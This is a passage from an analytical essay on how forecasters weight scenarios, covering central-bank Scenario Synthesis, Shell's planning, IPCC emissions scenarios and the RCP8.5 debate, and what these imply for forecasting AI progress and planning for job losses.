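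A newer method does give the scenarios probabilities, and revises them as data arrive. In *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) applied it to a similar hub's projections of flu hospital admissions. It selects the model runs that match the admissions observed so far, much as the AI Futures Project kept only the runs that matched its estimate of AI's effect on research. In tests on the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, the method predicted admissions better than the hub's original pool and identified the most likely scenarios early on. But Fiandrino and colleagues also use the probabilities to describe reality as a combination of scenarios, so 60 percent may mean that a scenario is the largest part of the combination, not that it has a 60 percent chance of coming true.

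## Weights fitted to an outside forecast: central-bank scenarios

Stacking needs a long record of outcomes, which forecasters of advanced AI don't have. Central-bank researchers have developed a method, called Scenario Synthesis, that needs no outcomes. They choose the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios as close as possible to a forecast made separately. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Adrian and colleagues developed it further in June 2026. The weights are rarely probabilities, but the method is good at finding gaps in a list of scenarios.

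### Stories without probabilities

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, staff at the Federal Reserve Board write a briefing on the economy. The risk chapter of the December 2018 briefing had two main exhibits. One described several scenarios, including a recession that starts in financial markets, and the other was a probability distribution for economic growth. Neither exhibit showed how likely the financial recession was or what could cause the very low growth at the bottom of the distribution.

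Adrian and colleagues trace this split between scenarios and distributions back decades. Scenarios usually come from large economic models, which can explain how a shock spreads but treat uncertainty crudely. Distributions come from surveys or statistical models, which can capture rare disasters better but explain little. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios with no probabilities and no main forecast, because American trade policy was so uncertain.

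### How the method chooses weights

The method starts with the *baseline*, the staff's main forecast, and the alternative scenarios. Each needs a full component forecast, but the Board publishes only a single growth figure for each alternative. Adrian and colleagues therefore shift the baseline's distribution until it is centred on that figure.

They then choose a *reference*, a separately made distribution that is meant to cover every way the economy could go. Finally, a computer searches for the weights that make the mixture most like the reference. If f(y) is the probability that the mixture gives to outcome y, and p(y) is the probability that the reference gives it, the measure of closeness is

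score = Σ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y))

For a continuous quantity such as growth, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which distribution to draw an outcome from, then shows the outcome to an ideal judge who knows both distributions. The score, called the *expected misclassification rate*, is the average probability that the judge would give to the wrong distribution. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the distributions are identical and the judge can only guess.

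Here is an invented example with two scenarios and two possible references.

| | Recession | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Credit crunch | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reference A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Best mixture for A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Reference B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Best mixture for B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

For reference A, weights of 0.75 on the baseline and 0.25 on the credit crunch give a perfect match. For reference B, the best weights are about 0.59 and 0.41, but the score is only 0.437. Both scenarios give slow growth a probability of at least 0.4, so no mixture of them can give it 0.2. The weights for B look as precise as those for A even though the mixture matches B poorly.

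A score of 0.437 is worse than it sounds, because two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart still score about 0.4, according to *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis*.

The researchers also restrict the weights in two ways. A small penalty keeps every weight above zero. Without it, a tiny change in the inputs could move all the weight from one scenario to a nearly identical one. In their main results, they don't let any alternative outweigh the baseline, which is meant to be the staff's central view.

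This baseline rule can change the weights a lot. *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* applies the method to the Board's December 2020 scenarios for growth in 2021. Without the rule, a scenario called "Inflationary pressures" gets a weight of 0.84 and the baseline gets 0.05. With the rule, each gets 0.45, and the score falls only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.490.

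The fit used only growth, and this scenario got a weight of 0.84 because its growth forecast happened to be the closest to the reference. The weight was therefore not a prediction of the surge in inflation that occurred in 2021.

### When a fitted weight is a probability

The weights are probabilities only in the special case where one model produces the baseline, the scenarios and the reference, and the assumptions form a partition. If M is the model and Aⱼ stands for the assumptions of scenario j, then

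p(y | M) = Σⱼ p(y | Aⱼ, M) × P(Aⱼ | M)

The weights P(Aⱼ | M) then reproduce the reference exactly. They are the probabilities that model M assigns to the assumptions, and M may be wrong. The computer will find these weights only if no others produce the same mixture and the researchers' restrictions allow them.

Outside this case, a weight measures how much a scenario helps to reproduce the reference, compared with the other scenarios on the list. The Board's scenarios for 2008 included one with strong exports and another in which the economy's capacity grew faster. Both forecast growth of 1.9 percent, so the fit couldn't distinguish them, and Adrian and colleagues dropped the export scenario. The capacity scenario then got a weight of 0.24 in one of their tests. The export scenario would have got the same weight if they had dropped the capacity scenario instead.

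### December 2007

The Board's staff wrote those scenarios in December 2007, the month the Great Recession began. Their baseline had the economy growing by 1.3 percent between the last quarter of 2007 and the last quarter of 2008. In the worst of their seven alternatives, a credit crunch, the economy shrank by 0.4 percent.

Adrian and colleagues compared this list with two reference forecasts from the same month. One was the average distribution from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which was nearly symmetric and centred on healthy growth. The other came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose staff wrote their own scenarios, weighted them by judgement and combined them.

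The New York Fed's staff had better information about banks than most forecasters did, because the institution supervised the largest ones and traded with Wall Street every day. They still didn't clearly foresee the crisis. In the October 2007 *Blackbook*, an internal briefing, they lowered the probabilities of two adverse scenarios. In the December *Blackbook*, they replaced one of them with a credit crunch. Their central forecast was 2.3 percent growth, and they thought the problems in housing and finance probably wouldn't cause a downturn over the medium term.

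Their weighted scenarios were much more useful than their central forecast. The weighted distribution gave roughly a 15 percent chance that average output would be lower in 2008 than in 2007, compared with about 3 percent in the survey. The New York figure is approximate because Adrian and colleagues had the AI model Claude read it off a bar chart. The researchers converted the two probabilities to 25 and 7 percent for growth between the fourth quarters of 2007 and 2008, which is the measure the Board forecast.

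The table shows the weights they fitted to each reference.

| Scenario | Growth forecast (%) | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
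| Interest rates follow market expectations | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Score of the mixture | | 0.430 | 0.452 |

The credit crunch gets about eighteen times as much weight with the New York reference as with the survey. The ties at 0.24 and 0.31 come from the rule that no alternative can outweigh the baseline. Although falling house prices were central to the crisis, the housing scenario gets almost no weight with either reference, because its growth forecast was too close to the baseline's to help match them.

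In their 2025 paper, Adrian and colleagues also used a third reference, which the New York Fed calculated years after 2007 by applying a statistical model to old data. With it, they gave the credit crunch a weight of 0.08. They also added a *backstop*, an artificial scenario with a wide spread, which got 0.27. A backstop serves a similar purpose to a catch-all hypothesis but has a definite distribution. They left the New York Fed's reference out of the 2026 paper because it wasn't available in 2007.

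The economy shrank by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters of 2008, according to current official figures. The published curves can be used to estimate the probability of a result at least that bad under each forecast.

| Forecast | Probability of growth of −2.5% or lower |
|---|---|
| New York Fed reference | About 8% |
| Credit crunch scenario alone | About 4% |
| Mixture fitted to the New York Fed reference | About 1% |
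| Professional forecasters | About 0.5% |
| Mixture fitted to the professional forecasters | About 0.1% |
| Board's baseline | Less than 0.1% |

The New York Fed's weighted scenarios did best by a wide margin. Fitting weights on the Board's scenarios to match them lost most of that advantage, because none of the Board's scenarios was severe enough. Anyone who trusts a reference forecast enough to fit weights to it should expect the reference to forecast better than the fitted mixture. The mixture is useful for explaining the reference in terms of the scenarios, or for showing that this can't be done.

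The New York staff kept revising their weights as the crisis developed. The New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008) for March described conditions as consistent with the vicious circle in the staff's credit-crunch scenario. The *Blackbook* (2008) for December put the probability of a global credit crunch at over 40 percent and that of a long global deflation at about 4 percent. These numbers may have been inaccurate, but they were the staff's credences, so a reader could treat them as probabilities and argue with them.

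### December 2018

The method worked much better on the scenarios from December 2018, when the economy was calm. Adrian and colleagues used one statistical reference from the New York Fed and another from the Board. They also fitted weights to growth and inflation together, using the New York reference.

| Scenario | New York reference, growth only | Board reference, growth only | New York reference, growth and inflation |
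|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Foreign slowdown | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Stronger supply side | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Greater interest rate sensitivity | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Financial recession | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Supply constraints | – | – | 0.01 |
| Score of the mixture | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.477 |

Both growth-only mixtures are very close to their references, but their weights on a financial recession differ by a factor of more than twenty. Adding inflation more than doubles the weight on a foreign slowdown, even without new information about foreign economies, because that scenario combined weak growth with low inflation and the New York reference had a high probability of low inflation.

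Adrian and colleagues are usually careful to call these numbers weights. But in a sample summary for policymakers, they describe the 0.48 as weight on "the Baseline materializing one year ahead", which most readers would take to mean a 48 percent chance. There was no recession in 2019, so the outcome did not severely test any of these forecasts.

### From weights to interest rates

Central banks have begun to use the method. In *Towards a method for guiding monetary policy in times of great uncertainty*, Lhuissier (2026) applied it at the Banque de France to the euro area's June 2025 scenarios, which differed mainly in the outcome of the trade dispute with the United States. Lhuissier fitted the weights to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The baseline got about 30 percent, a moderate scenario 27 percent and a severe one 12 percent. An artificial scenario called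 "Other" got about 30 percent, which Lhuissier takes as evidence that the list of scenarios was incomplete.

Lhuissier states that the weights are not the scenarios' probabilities, but uses them to combine the best interest-rate path for each scenario into one. The combined path had a cut in June 2025 and another before the end of the year. The European Central Bank didn't make the second cut, because the economy held up better than expected.

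This use of the weights is hard to justify. If they aren't probabilities, a path that depends on them isn't the best response to anyone's beliefs about the economy. "Other" has no economic story, so it has no obvious interest rate to go with it. Adrian and colleagues also warn that, even with real probabilities, averaging the best policy for each scenario wouldn't give the best overall policy, because policy changes what happens and what people expect.

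### A reference for AI

To use this method for advanced AI, a forecaster would need a good reference forecast that is independent of the scenarios. Surveys are the easiest to find. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked economists to forecast growth overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

But those overall forecasts may already rest on the same scenarios. Suppose an economist gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent and uses them to average the scenario forecasts into an overall one. Fitting the scenarios to that overall forecast would return weights of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 with a perfect score of 0.5. The forecaster would have learned only what the economist already believed, even though the score would look like strong confirmation.

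The 2007 test had a milder form of this problem. The New York reference was itself a weighted mixture of scenarios, one of which was a credit crunch. The weight of 0.24 on the Board's credit crunch therefore partly reflected the New York staff's decision to include such a scenario.

Prediction markets would help only if traders had information that wasn't in the scenarios, and many of them probably read the same AI forecasts. A trend can be extrapolated without relying on any scenario, but the AI Futures Project used METR's trend in task length to build its own forecasts, so fitting its scenarios to that trend would count the same evidence twice. A survey of experts who haven't seen the scenarios would be a better reference, though such experts may be hard to find in a field this small.

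Even an independent reference may not determine the weights. The economists' median growth forecasts to 2030 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent for slow, moderate and rapid progress. If these are treated as means, and growth has a standard deviation of 1.4 points in each scenario, the economists' average weights of 0.386, 0.474 and 0.140 produce almost the same growth distribution as weights of 0.64, 0 and 0.36. A comparison of the two mixtures would score above 0.499. A growth forecast therefore can't show whether rapid progress should get a weight of 14 or 36 percent.

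Fitting to a quantity that differs more between scenarios, such as the length of tasks AI can do, would determine the weights more precisely. But the forecaster would then need a trustworthy outside forecast of task length, and extrapolations of task length differ enormously after a few years.

### Finding gaps in a list

The method is more convincing as a test of the scenario list, because a gap between the mixture and the outside forecast can be real even if the weights mean nothing. A mixture can't give an event a higher probability than the event's highest probability in any one scenario. In 2007, the probability of growth of −2.5 percent or lower was about 8 percent in the New York reference and about 4 percent in the Board's credit-crunch scenario. No choice of weights could have closed that gap. The Board's staff needed a worse scenario, and probably a different model, since theirs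 left out fire sales and bank runs.

People who write AI scenarios could run the same check by hand. If survey respondents see a 10 percent chance that annual growth will exceed 10 percent, and the chance is no more than 2 percent under any scenario on the list, the list is missing something the respondents consider possible. The writers could ask what the respondents have in mind and add a scenario for it.

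The overall score is less reliable than this check because the researchers' restrictions can lower it. For the professional forecasters in 2007, the "More room to grow" scenario alone scored 0.469, better than the fitted mixture's 0.452. The baseline rule had limited that scenario's weight, so part of the apparent gap came from the rule rather than the list of scenarios.

A high score doesn't prove that a list of scenarios is complete, either. Adrian and colleagues point out that scenarios can match the numbers without covering the important causes. A single vague scenario with a wide enough spread might closely match a survey of AI experts yet leave out every specific danger they had in mind.

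The test also depends on the quality of the reference forecast. Judged against the professional forecasters, the Board's December 2007 list lacked a sufficiently optimistic scenario.

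## The case for leaving scenarios unweighted: emissions scenarios

Central-bank researchers fit weights to an outside forecast because nobody can say directly how likely each scenario is. Many planners respond to the same problem by leaving their scenarios unweighted. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe scenario planning as a way to improve decisions "without trying to predict the future". The longest test of this approach is in climate research, where the main emissions scenarios have come without probabilities since 2000. There is now a record of what readers do with them.

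### Shell's planners

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous. In 1965 it adopted a computerised planning system that forecast six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, thought such forecasts were dangerous because they were often accurate. Managers came to rely on them, but the forecasts failed at major turning points. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

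Wack wanted to change how managers thought the world worked. Shell's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic growth, and managers didn't know what to do with them. The planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, while Indonesia needed the money but had limited reserves. No exporter had both ample reserves and enough use for the revenue, so the planners concluded that producers would pump less oil than Shell's plans assumed.

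In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies fell short around 1975 and prices rose sharply. In the B family there was enough oil, and the planners used it to show managers how many unlikely things would have to happen for business to continue as usual. One B scenario needed three "miracles": enough new oil in every region, producers willing to sell all of it, and no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves the scenario needed. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the probability that all would succeed would be 0.3³, or under 3 percent.

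The oil embargo came in October 1973. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios, and the embargo persuaded those who still doubted the 1973 scenarios.

Wack and his colleague Ted Newland deliberately avoided probabilistic forecasts and asked only that scenarios be plausible, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013). Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work at Shell, argue that managers can discuss a story without having to defend it or agree with the boss, as they would with an official forecast. They also report that when Shell offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 Shell usually offered two.

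These are good reasons to keep numbers out of a meeting, but Shell's planners still judged how likely their scenarios were. Wack calls the A family "the most likely outcome". By 1973 the team had dropped the B family and treated a disruption as certain, with only its timing in doubt. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Shell's most famous scenarios therefore had weights, expressed in words, with a weight close to 1 on a disruption.

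### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert of RAND and three climate researchers gave the refusal to weight scenarios a more rigorous basis in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic et al., 2004). They define *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values for ranking outcomes. The usual approach is to estimate probabilities and choose the plan with the best expected result. Under deep uncertainty, they argue, experts' probabilities may be badly wrong, and a policy based on them may prepare for too few futures. People also tend to believe whichever experts' numbers suit their politics, so publishing probabilities may not settle disagreements.

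Their alternative, *robust decision-making*, starts with a proposed plan. An analyst simulates many futures, as in scenario discovery, to find the kinds in which the plan does badly, and then looks for a cheap way to protect it against them. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Analysts consider probabilities at the end. In a study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the best near-term climate strategy depended mainly on how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate were, and the other uncertainties hardly mattered. Policymakers therefore had to judge only whether those two probabilities were high enough to justify a different strategy, which is much easier than agreeing on a probability distribution for every uncertainty.

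Lempert and colleagues don't claim this removes subjective judgement, since somebody still has to choose the models, the ranges of inputs and the plans to compare. They also accept that the usual approach is probably better when a problem is scientifically well defined or there is little opportunity to hedge.

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice about artificial general intelligence. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". One reason is that officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues prefer forecasts of what would happen under different policies.

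Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is slow. For policies that depend on timing, they want governments to name in advance the evidence that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. By November 2026 the best model's reported time horizon was about a working week, so that evidence may come soon. They also warn against making any response automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without policy changing much.

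This advice still relies on rough probabilities. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Suppose being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad, and preparation would prevent all of that harm. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of the short timeline is above 10 percent, but not if it is 1 percent. They acknowledge the danger that people can use the difference in harm to justify almost any amount of precaution.

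### When the probability depends on the decision

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions during the 21st century. They came from six computer models and assumed no new climate policies. The IPCC called scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and said none of the 40 was the most likely.

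*Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report by the US Climate Change Science Program, sets out one argument for not assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios, based on who will use them. A port manager deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions, and can sensibly ask how likely each path is. But when governments negotiate emissions cuts, the likelihood of each path depends on what they decide. If they forecast only mild warming because they assume deep cuts, and then decide that cuts are unnecessary, they contradict their own forecast.

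Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people change their behaviour in response to forecasts, in ways nobody can predict well. But they see promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which also seems the right answer to the governments' problem. Population, economic growth and technology remain uncertain under any given policy, so forecasters can still weight scenarios separately for each policy. The AI Futures Project does part of this when it forecasts AI assuming that nobody slows it down.

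### The dispute of 2001

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that the IPCC had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios. Schneider (2001) argued that a sensible response to warming requires an assessment of how likely it is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, users will make up their own. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the argument by saying that experts can at least use established techniques to limit the well-known biases in such judgements, while most users can't.

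Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that social futures can't have probabilities in the way physical quantities can. Scientists can estimate how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles by comparing models with measurements, but the coming century's politics and technology will unfold only once and depend on choices that people haven't made yet.

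That rules out probabilities based on repeated observations, but not credences, which people form all the time about unique events such as elections and the arrival of new technologies. Lempert and colleagues, who include Nakicenovic, make the stronger case three years later. They accept that experts can produce such numbers, but doubt that the numbers will be good enough, or widely enough accepted, to base policy on.

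In July 2001 the climate scientists Wigley and Raper published an example of scenario weighting, *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. The IPCC had just projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, without saying how likely any part of that range was. Wigley and Raper gave equal weight to 35 of the emissions scenarios and combined each with 25 values for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other uncertain quantities. This required 109,375 runs (35 × 25 × 5³) of a simple climate model.

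| Warming from 1990 to 2100 | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 3.1°C |
| 90 percent range | 1.7 to 4.9°C |
| Probability of less than 1.4°C | 1.7% |
| Probability of more than 5.8°C | 0.6% |

Readers could learn from this that both ends of the IPCC's range were very unlikely, which was important and not apparent from the range itself. But the calculation depends on weighting the scenarios equally, which Wigley and Raper did because the IPCC had declined to call any scenario most likely. That didn't mean the IPCC believed the scenarios were equally probable.

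Equal weights also give more influence to whichever kind of future the modellers wrote the most scenarios about. The 40 scenarios belonged to four families, with 17 in the largest and 6 in the smallest. Weighting the scenarios equally gives the largest family 43 percent of the total weight, while weighting the families equally gives it 25 percent.

The probabilities of extreme outcomes are especially sensitive to this choice. Suppose the entire 0.6 percent chance of warming above 5.8°C came from the seven scenarios with the highest emissions, which together had a fifth of the weight. Doubling their weight would double that chance. Wigley and Raper said the equal weights needed further investigation. They suspected the highest scenarios overstated warming, partly because countries would probably act against the severe ozone pollution that some of these scenarios implied.

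### How readers weighted RCP8.5

Around 2011 climate researchers adopted four new pathways, again without probabilities. Each is named for its approximate extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy.

Many people nevertheless read RCP8.5 as the default future. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, criticised researchers, policymakers and journalists for presenting it as the likely result of carrying on as before. The scenario implied about 5°C of warming by 2100 and roughly a fivefold increase in coal use, whereas policies already in place pointed to about 3°C.

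The US Climate Change Science Program had warned of this kind of mistake in 2007, using the example of a scenario in which a major ice sheet collapses. Users might give such a scenario far too much probability because it is vivid, or because they assume experts would include it only if they thought it likely. The program also found that most studies had used just two or three of the IPCC's 40 scenarios. A study that runs only a very high and a very low scenario has no results for anything in between, and some readers will treat the high one as what happens if governments do nothing.

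Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the pathway's, and judged it the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use, which recent estimates put higher than RCP8.5 had assumed. This shortfall nearly offset the pathway's excess fossil-fuel emissions, which reached about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, compared with a real figure of about 37 billion just before the pandemic.

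Even a perfect match up to 2020 would have been weak evidence about 2100, just as METR's early data couldn't distinguish an exponential from a sigmoid. Recent growth can also mislead. Raupach and colleagues (2007), in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, found that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in even the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios. Growth then slowed in the 2010s. Somebody who kept explicit weights would have raised those on the high scenarios in 2007 and lowered them by 2020, while an unweighted list had no place to record either change.

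Some researchers did estimate how likely the high end was, and they disagreed. In *Likelihood of climate change pathways under uncertainty on fossil fuel resource availability*, Capellán-Pérez and colleagues (2016) put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 12 percent, after accounting for limits on the supply of fossil fuel. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) put it above 35 percent, because economists thought very fast growth was more likely than the standard scenarios implied.

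A threefold disagreement supports Lempert and colleagues' doubts about consensus probabilities. But both teams published their reasons along with their numbers, so readers can see that the dispute is partly about coal reserves and economic growth, and can look for evidence on each. The many people who read RCP8.5 as "business as usual" were also making a probability judgement, but they gave no reasons that anyone could check.

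The newest scenario set moves some way towards Schneider's position. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2025) sets out the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, and its highest emissions are lower than the previous set's. Its designers judge emissions as high as those in the previous top scenario to be implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. They still don't give the remaining scenarios probabilities, but dropping a scenario as implausible gives it a weight of about zero, which is the easiest of the judgements that the IPCC avoided in 2000.

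### Choosing a plan implies weights

The strongest reply to people who refuse to weight scenarios is that they have to act anyway. Suppose a labour ministry is deciding how much to spend preparing for job losses from AI. It can wait, expand its programmes in stages or build everything now. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. *Regret* is how far a plan's payoff falls short of the best plan's payoff in the scenario that happens.

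| Plan | Payoff if progress is slow | Payoff if progress is rapid | Average payoff if rapid has a 14% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 86 | 90 |
| Build in stages | 85 | 60 | 81.5 | 30 |
| Build everything now | 60 | 90 | 64 | 40 |

With a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, waiting has the best average outcome. A planner who refuses to use probabilities might instead build in stages, because that plan has the smallest worst-case regret.

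Other planners advise treating all scenarios as equally likely and preparing for each. Millett (2009) contrasts this argument with the case for explicit probabilities in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*. If each scenario is given a 50 percent probability, building everything now has the best average, 75, compared with 72.5 for building in stages and 50 for waiting. So the three approaches lead to three different plans, and the ministry can't avoid the question of how to weight the scenarios by declining to discuss it.

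Building in stages has the best average only if the chance of rapid progress is between 20 and about 45 percent. A ministry that chooses it may believe the chance is in that range, or it may think rapid progress is less likely and accept a worse average to avoid a disaster. Both reasons are defensible, but taxpayers can't tell which one the ministry has, or argue with it, unless the ministry says how likely it thinks rapid progress is.

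People often give unweighted scenarios hidden weights that suit them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders rejected a set of scenarios in 2006. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and they wrote alternatives that kept the centre dominant. The rejected scenarios had no probabilities, so the leaders used their own, which were apparently close to zero. The discussions eventually helped the centre to form commercial partnerships. Another study they describe examined the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave few details of their assumptions, and the scenarios varied so much that a company could pick a future that made it look good.

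### Robustness over a range of weights

Lempert and colleagues have a good answer to this. A planner can use probabilities to compare plans without believing that any one set of them is correct. In the ministry's case, if the probability of rapid progress is above 20 percent, building in stages does better on average than waiting. An official who puts it at 25 percent and another who puts it at 40 can therefore agree on the plan without settling their disagreement about AI.

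The ministry can also choose the plan that does tolerably well over a range of weights, which doesn't require a single probability. If everyone accepts that the chance of rapid progress is between 10 and 40 percent, building in stages is a sensible choice because its average score is never more than 7.5 points below the best plan's. Waiting can be 15 points behind, and building everything now can be 27 behind.

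It does need a range of probabilities, and choosing that range is a judgement about weights. If everyone put the chance of rapid progress between 5 and 15 percent, waiting would be best across the whole range. Actual forecasts don't settle whether to wait. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid progress an average of 14 percent, but economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later gave it a median of 20 percent, exactly the point where the ministry should be indifferent between waiting and building in stages. In this case, it would be worth putting more work into estimating the probability.

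Leaving out probabilities has another drawback, which is that the plan then depends heavily on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a third scenario, "extremely rapid progress", in which waiting scores −150, building in stages scores 0 and building everything now scores 80. The largest regrets become 230, 80 and 40 respectively, so the rule of minimising the largest regret switches to building everything now, even if the new scenario has only a one-in-a-million chance. RCP8.5 could affect climate planning in the same way, since a planner who insists on coping with every scenario on the list has to budget for the most extreme one.

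A break-even probability avoids this problem. If rapid progress keeps its 14 percent and the new scenario, extremely rapid progress, takes its probability from slow progress, building everything has a better average than building in stages only when the probability of extremely rapid progress is above about 16 percent. People who can't say whether that probability is 1 or 5 percent can still agree that it is below 16. This is the best version of the case against weighting, but it still uses weights and drops only the demand that people agree on a single set of them.

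### Tying scenarios to short-run questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose a way to improve the weights over time. Planners first write scenarios to identify the futures that matter. They then work backwards to events in the next few months or years that would be more likely if the world were heading for one scenario than for another. Skilled forecasters estimate the probabilities of those events. As the forecasts change and the events happen or don't, planners learn which scenario the world is moving towards.

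For the ministry, a useful question might be whether AI will handle a certain share of customer-service calls by the end of next year. Suppose the chance is 80 percent if rapid progress is coming and 40 percent if it isn't. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability of rapid progress from 14 percent to

(0.14 × 0.8) / (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.4) ≈ 0.25

That is above the 20 percent threshold, so the ministry should stop waiting and start building in stages. If the event doesn't happen, the probability falls to about 5 percent. The ministry's own numbers imply a 46 percent chance of the event, so if forecasters with good records put it at 70 percent before the year is over, the ministry should find out what they know.

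The method depends on the 80 and 40 percent, which somebody has to estimate from an understanding of how each scenario would unfold. Several questions about the same trend also shouldn't count as separate evidence. But the estimates are about the near future, so forecasters soon find out how good they are at making them.

Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Forecasters seem to need the practice. In an experiment they describe, which ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, including one in mathematics. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to questions about the distant future.

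Well-chosen questions might have shortened the argument over RCP8.5. Total emissions followed the pathway closely until 2020, so a forecaster who tracked only the total would have seen little reason to doubt it. But the pathway depended on coal use climbing for the rest of the century, and coal use hardly grew between 2013 and 2020. The answer to a question about coal would have counted against the pathway years before total emissions did.
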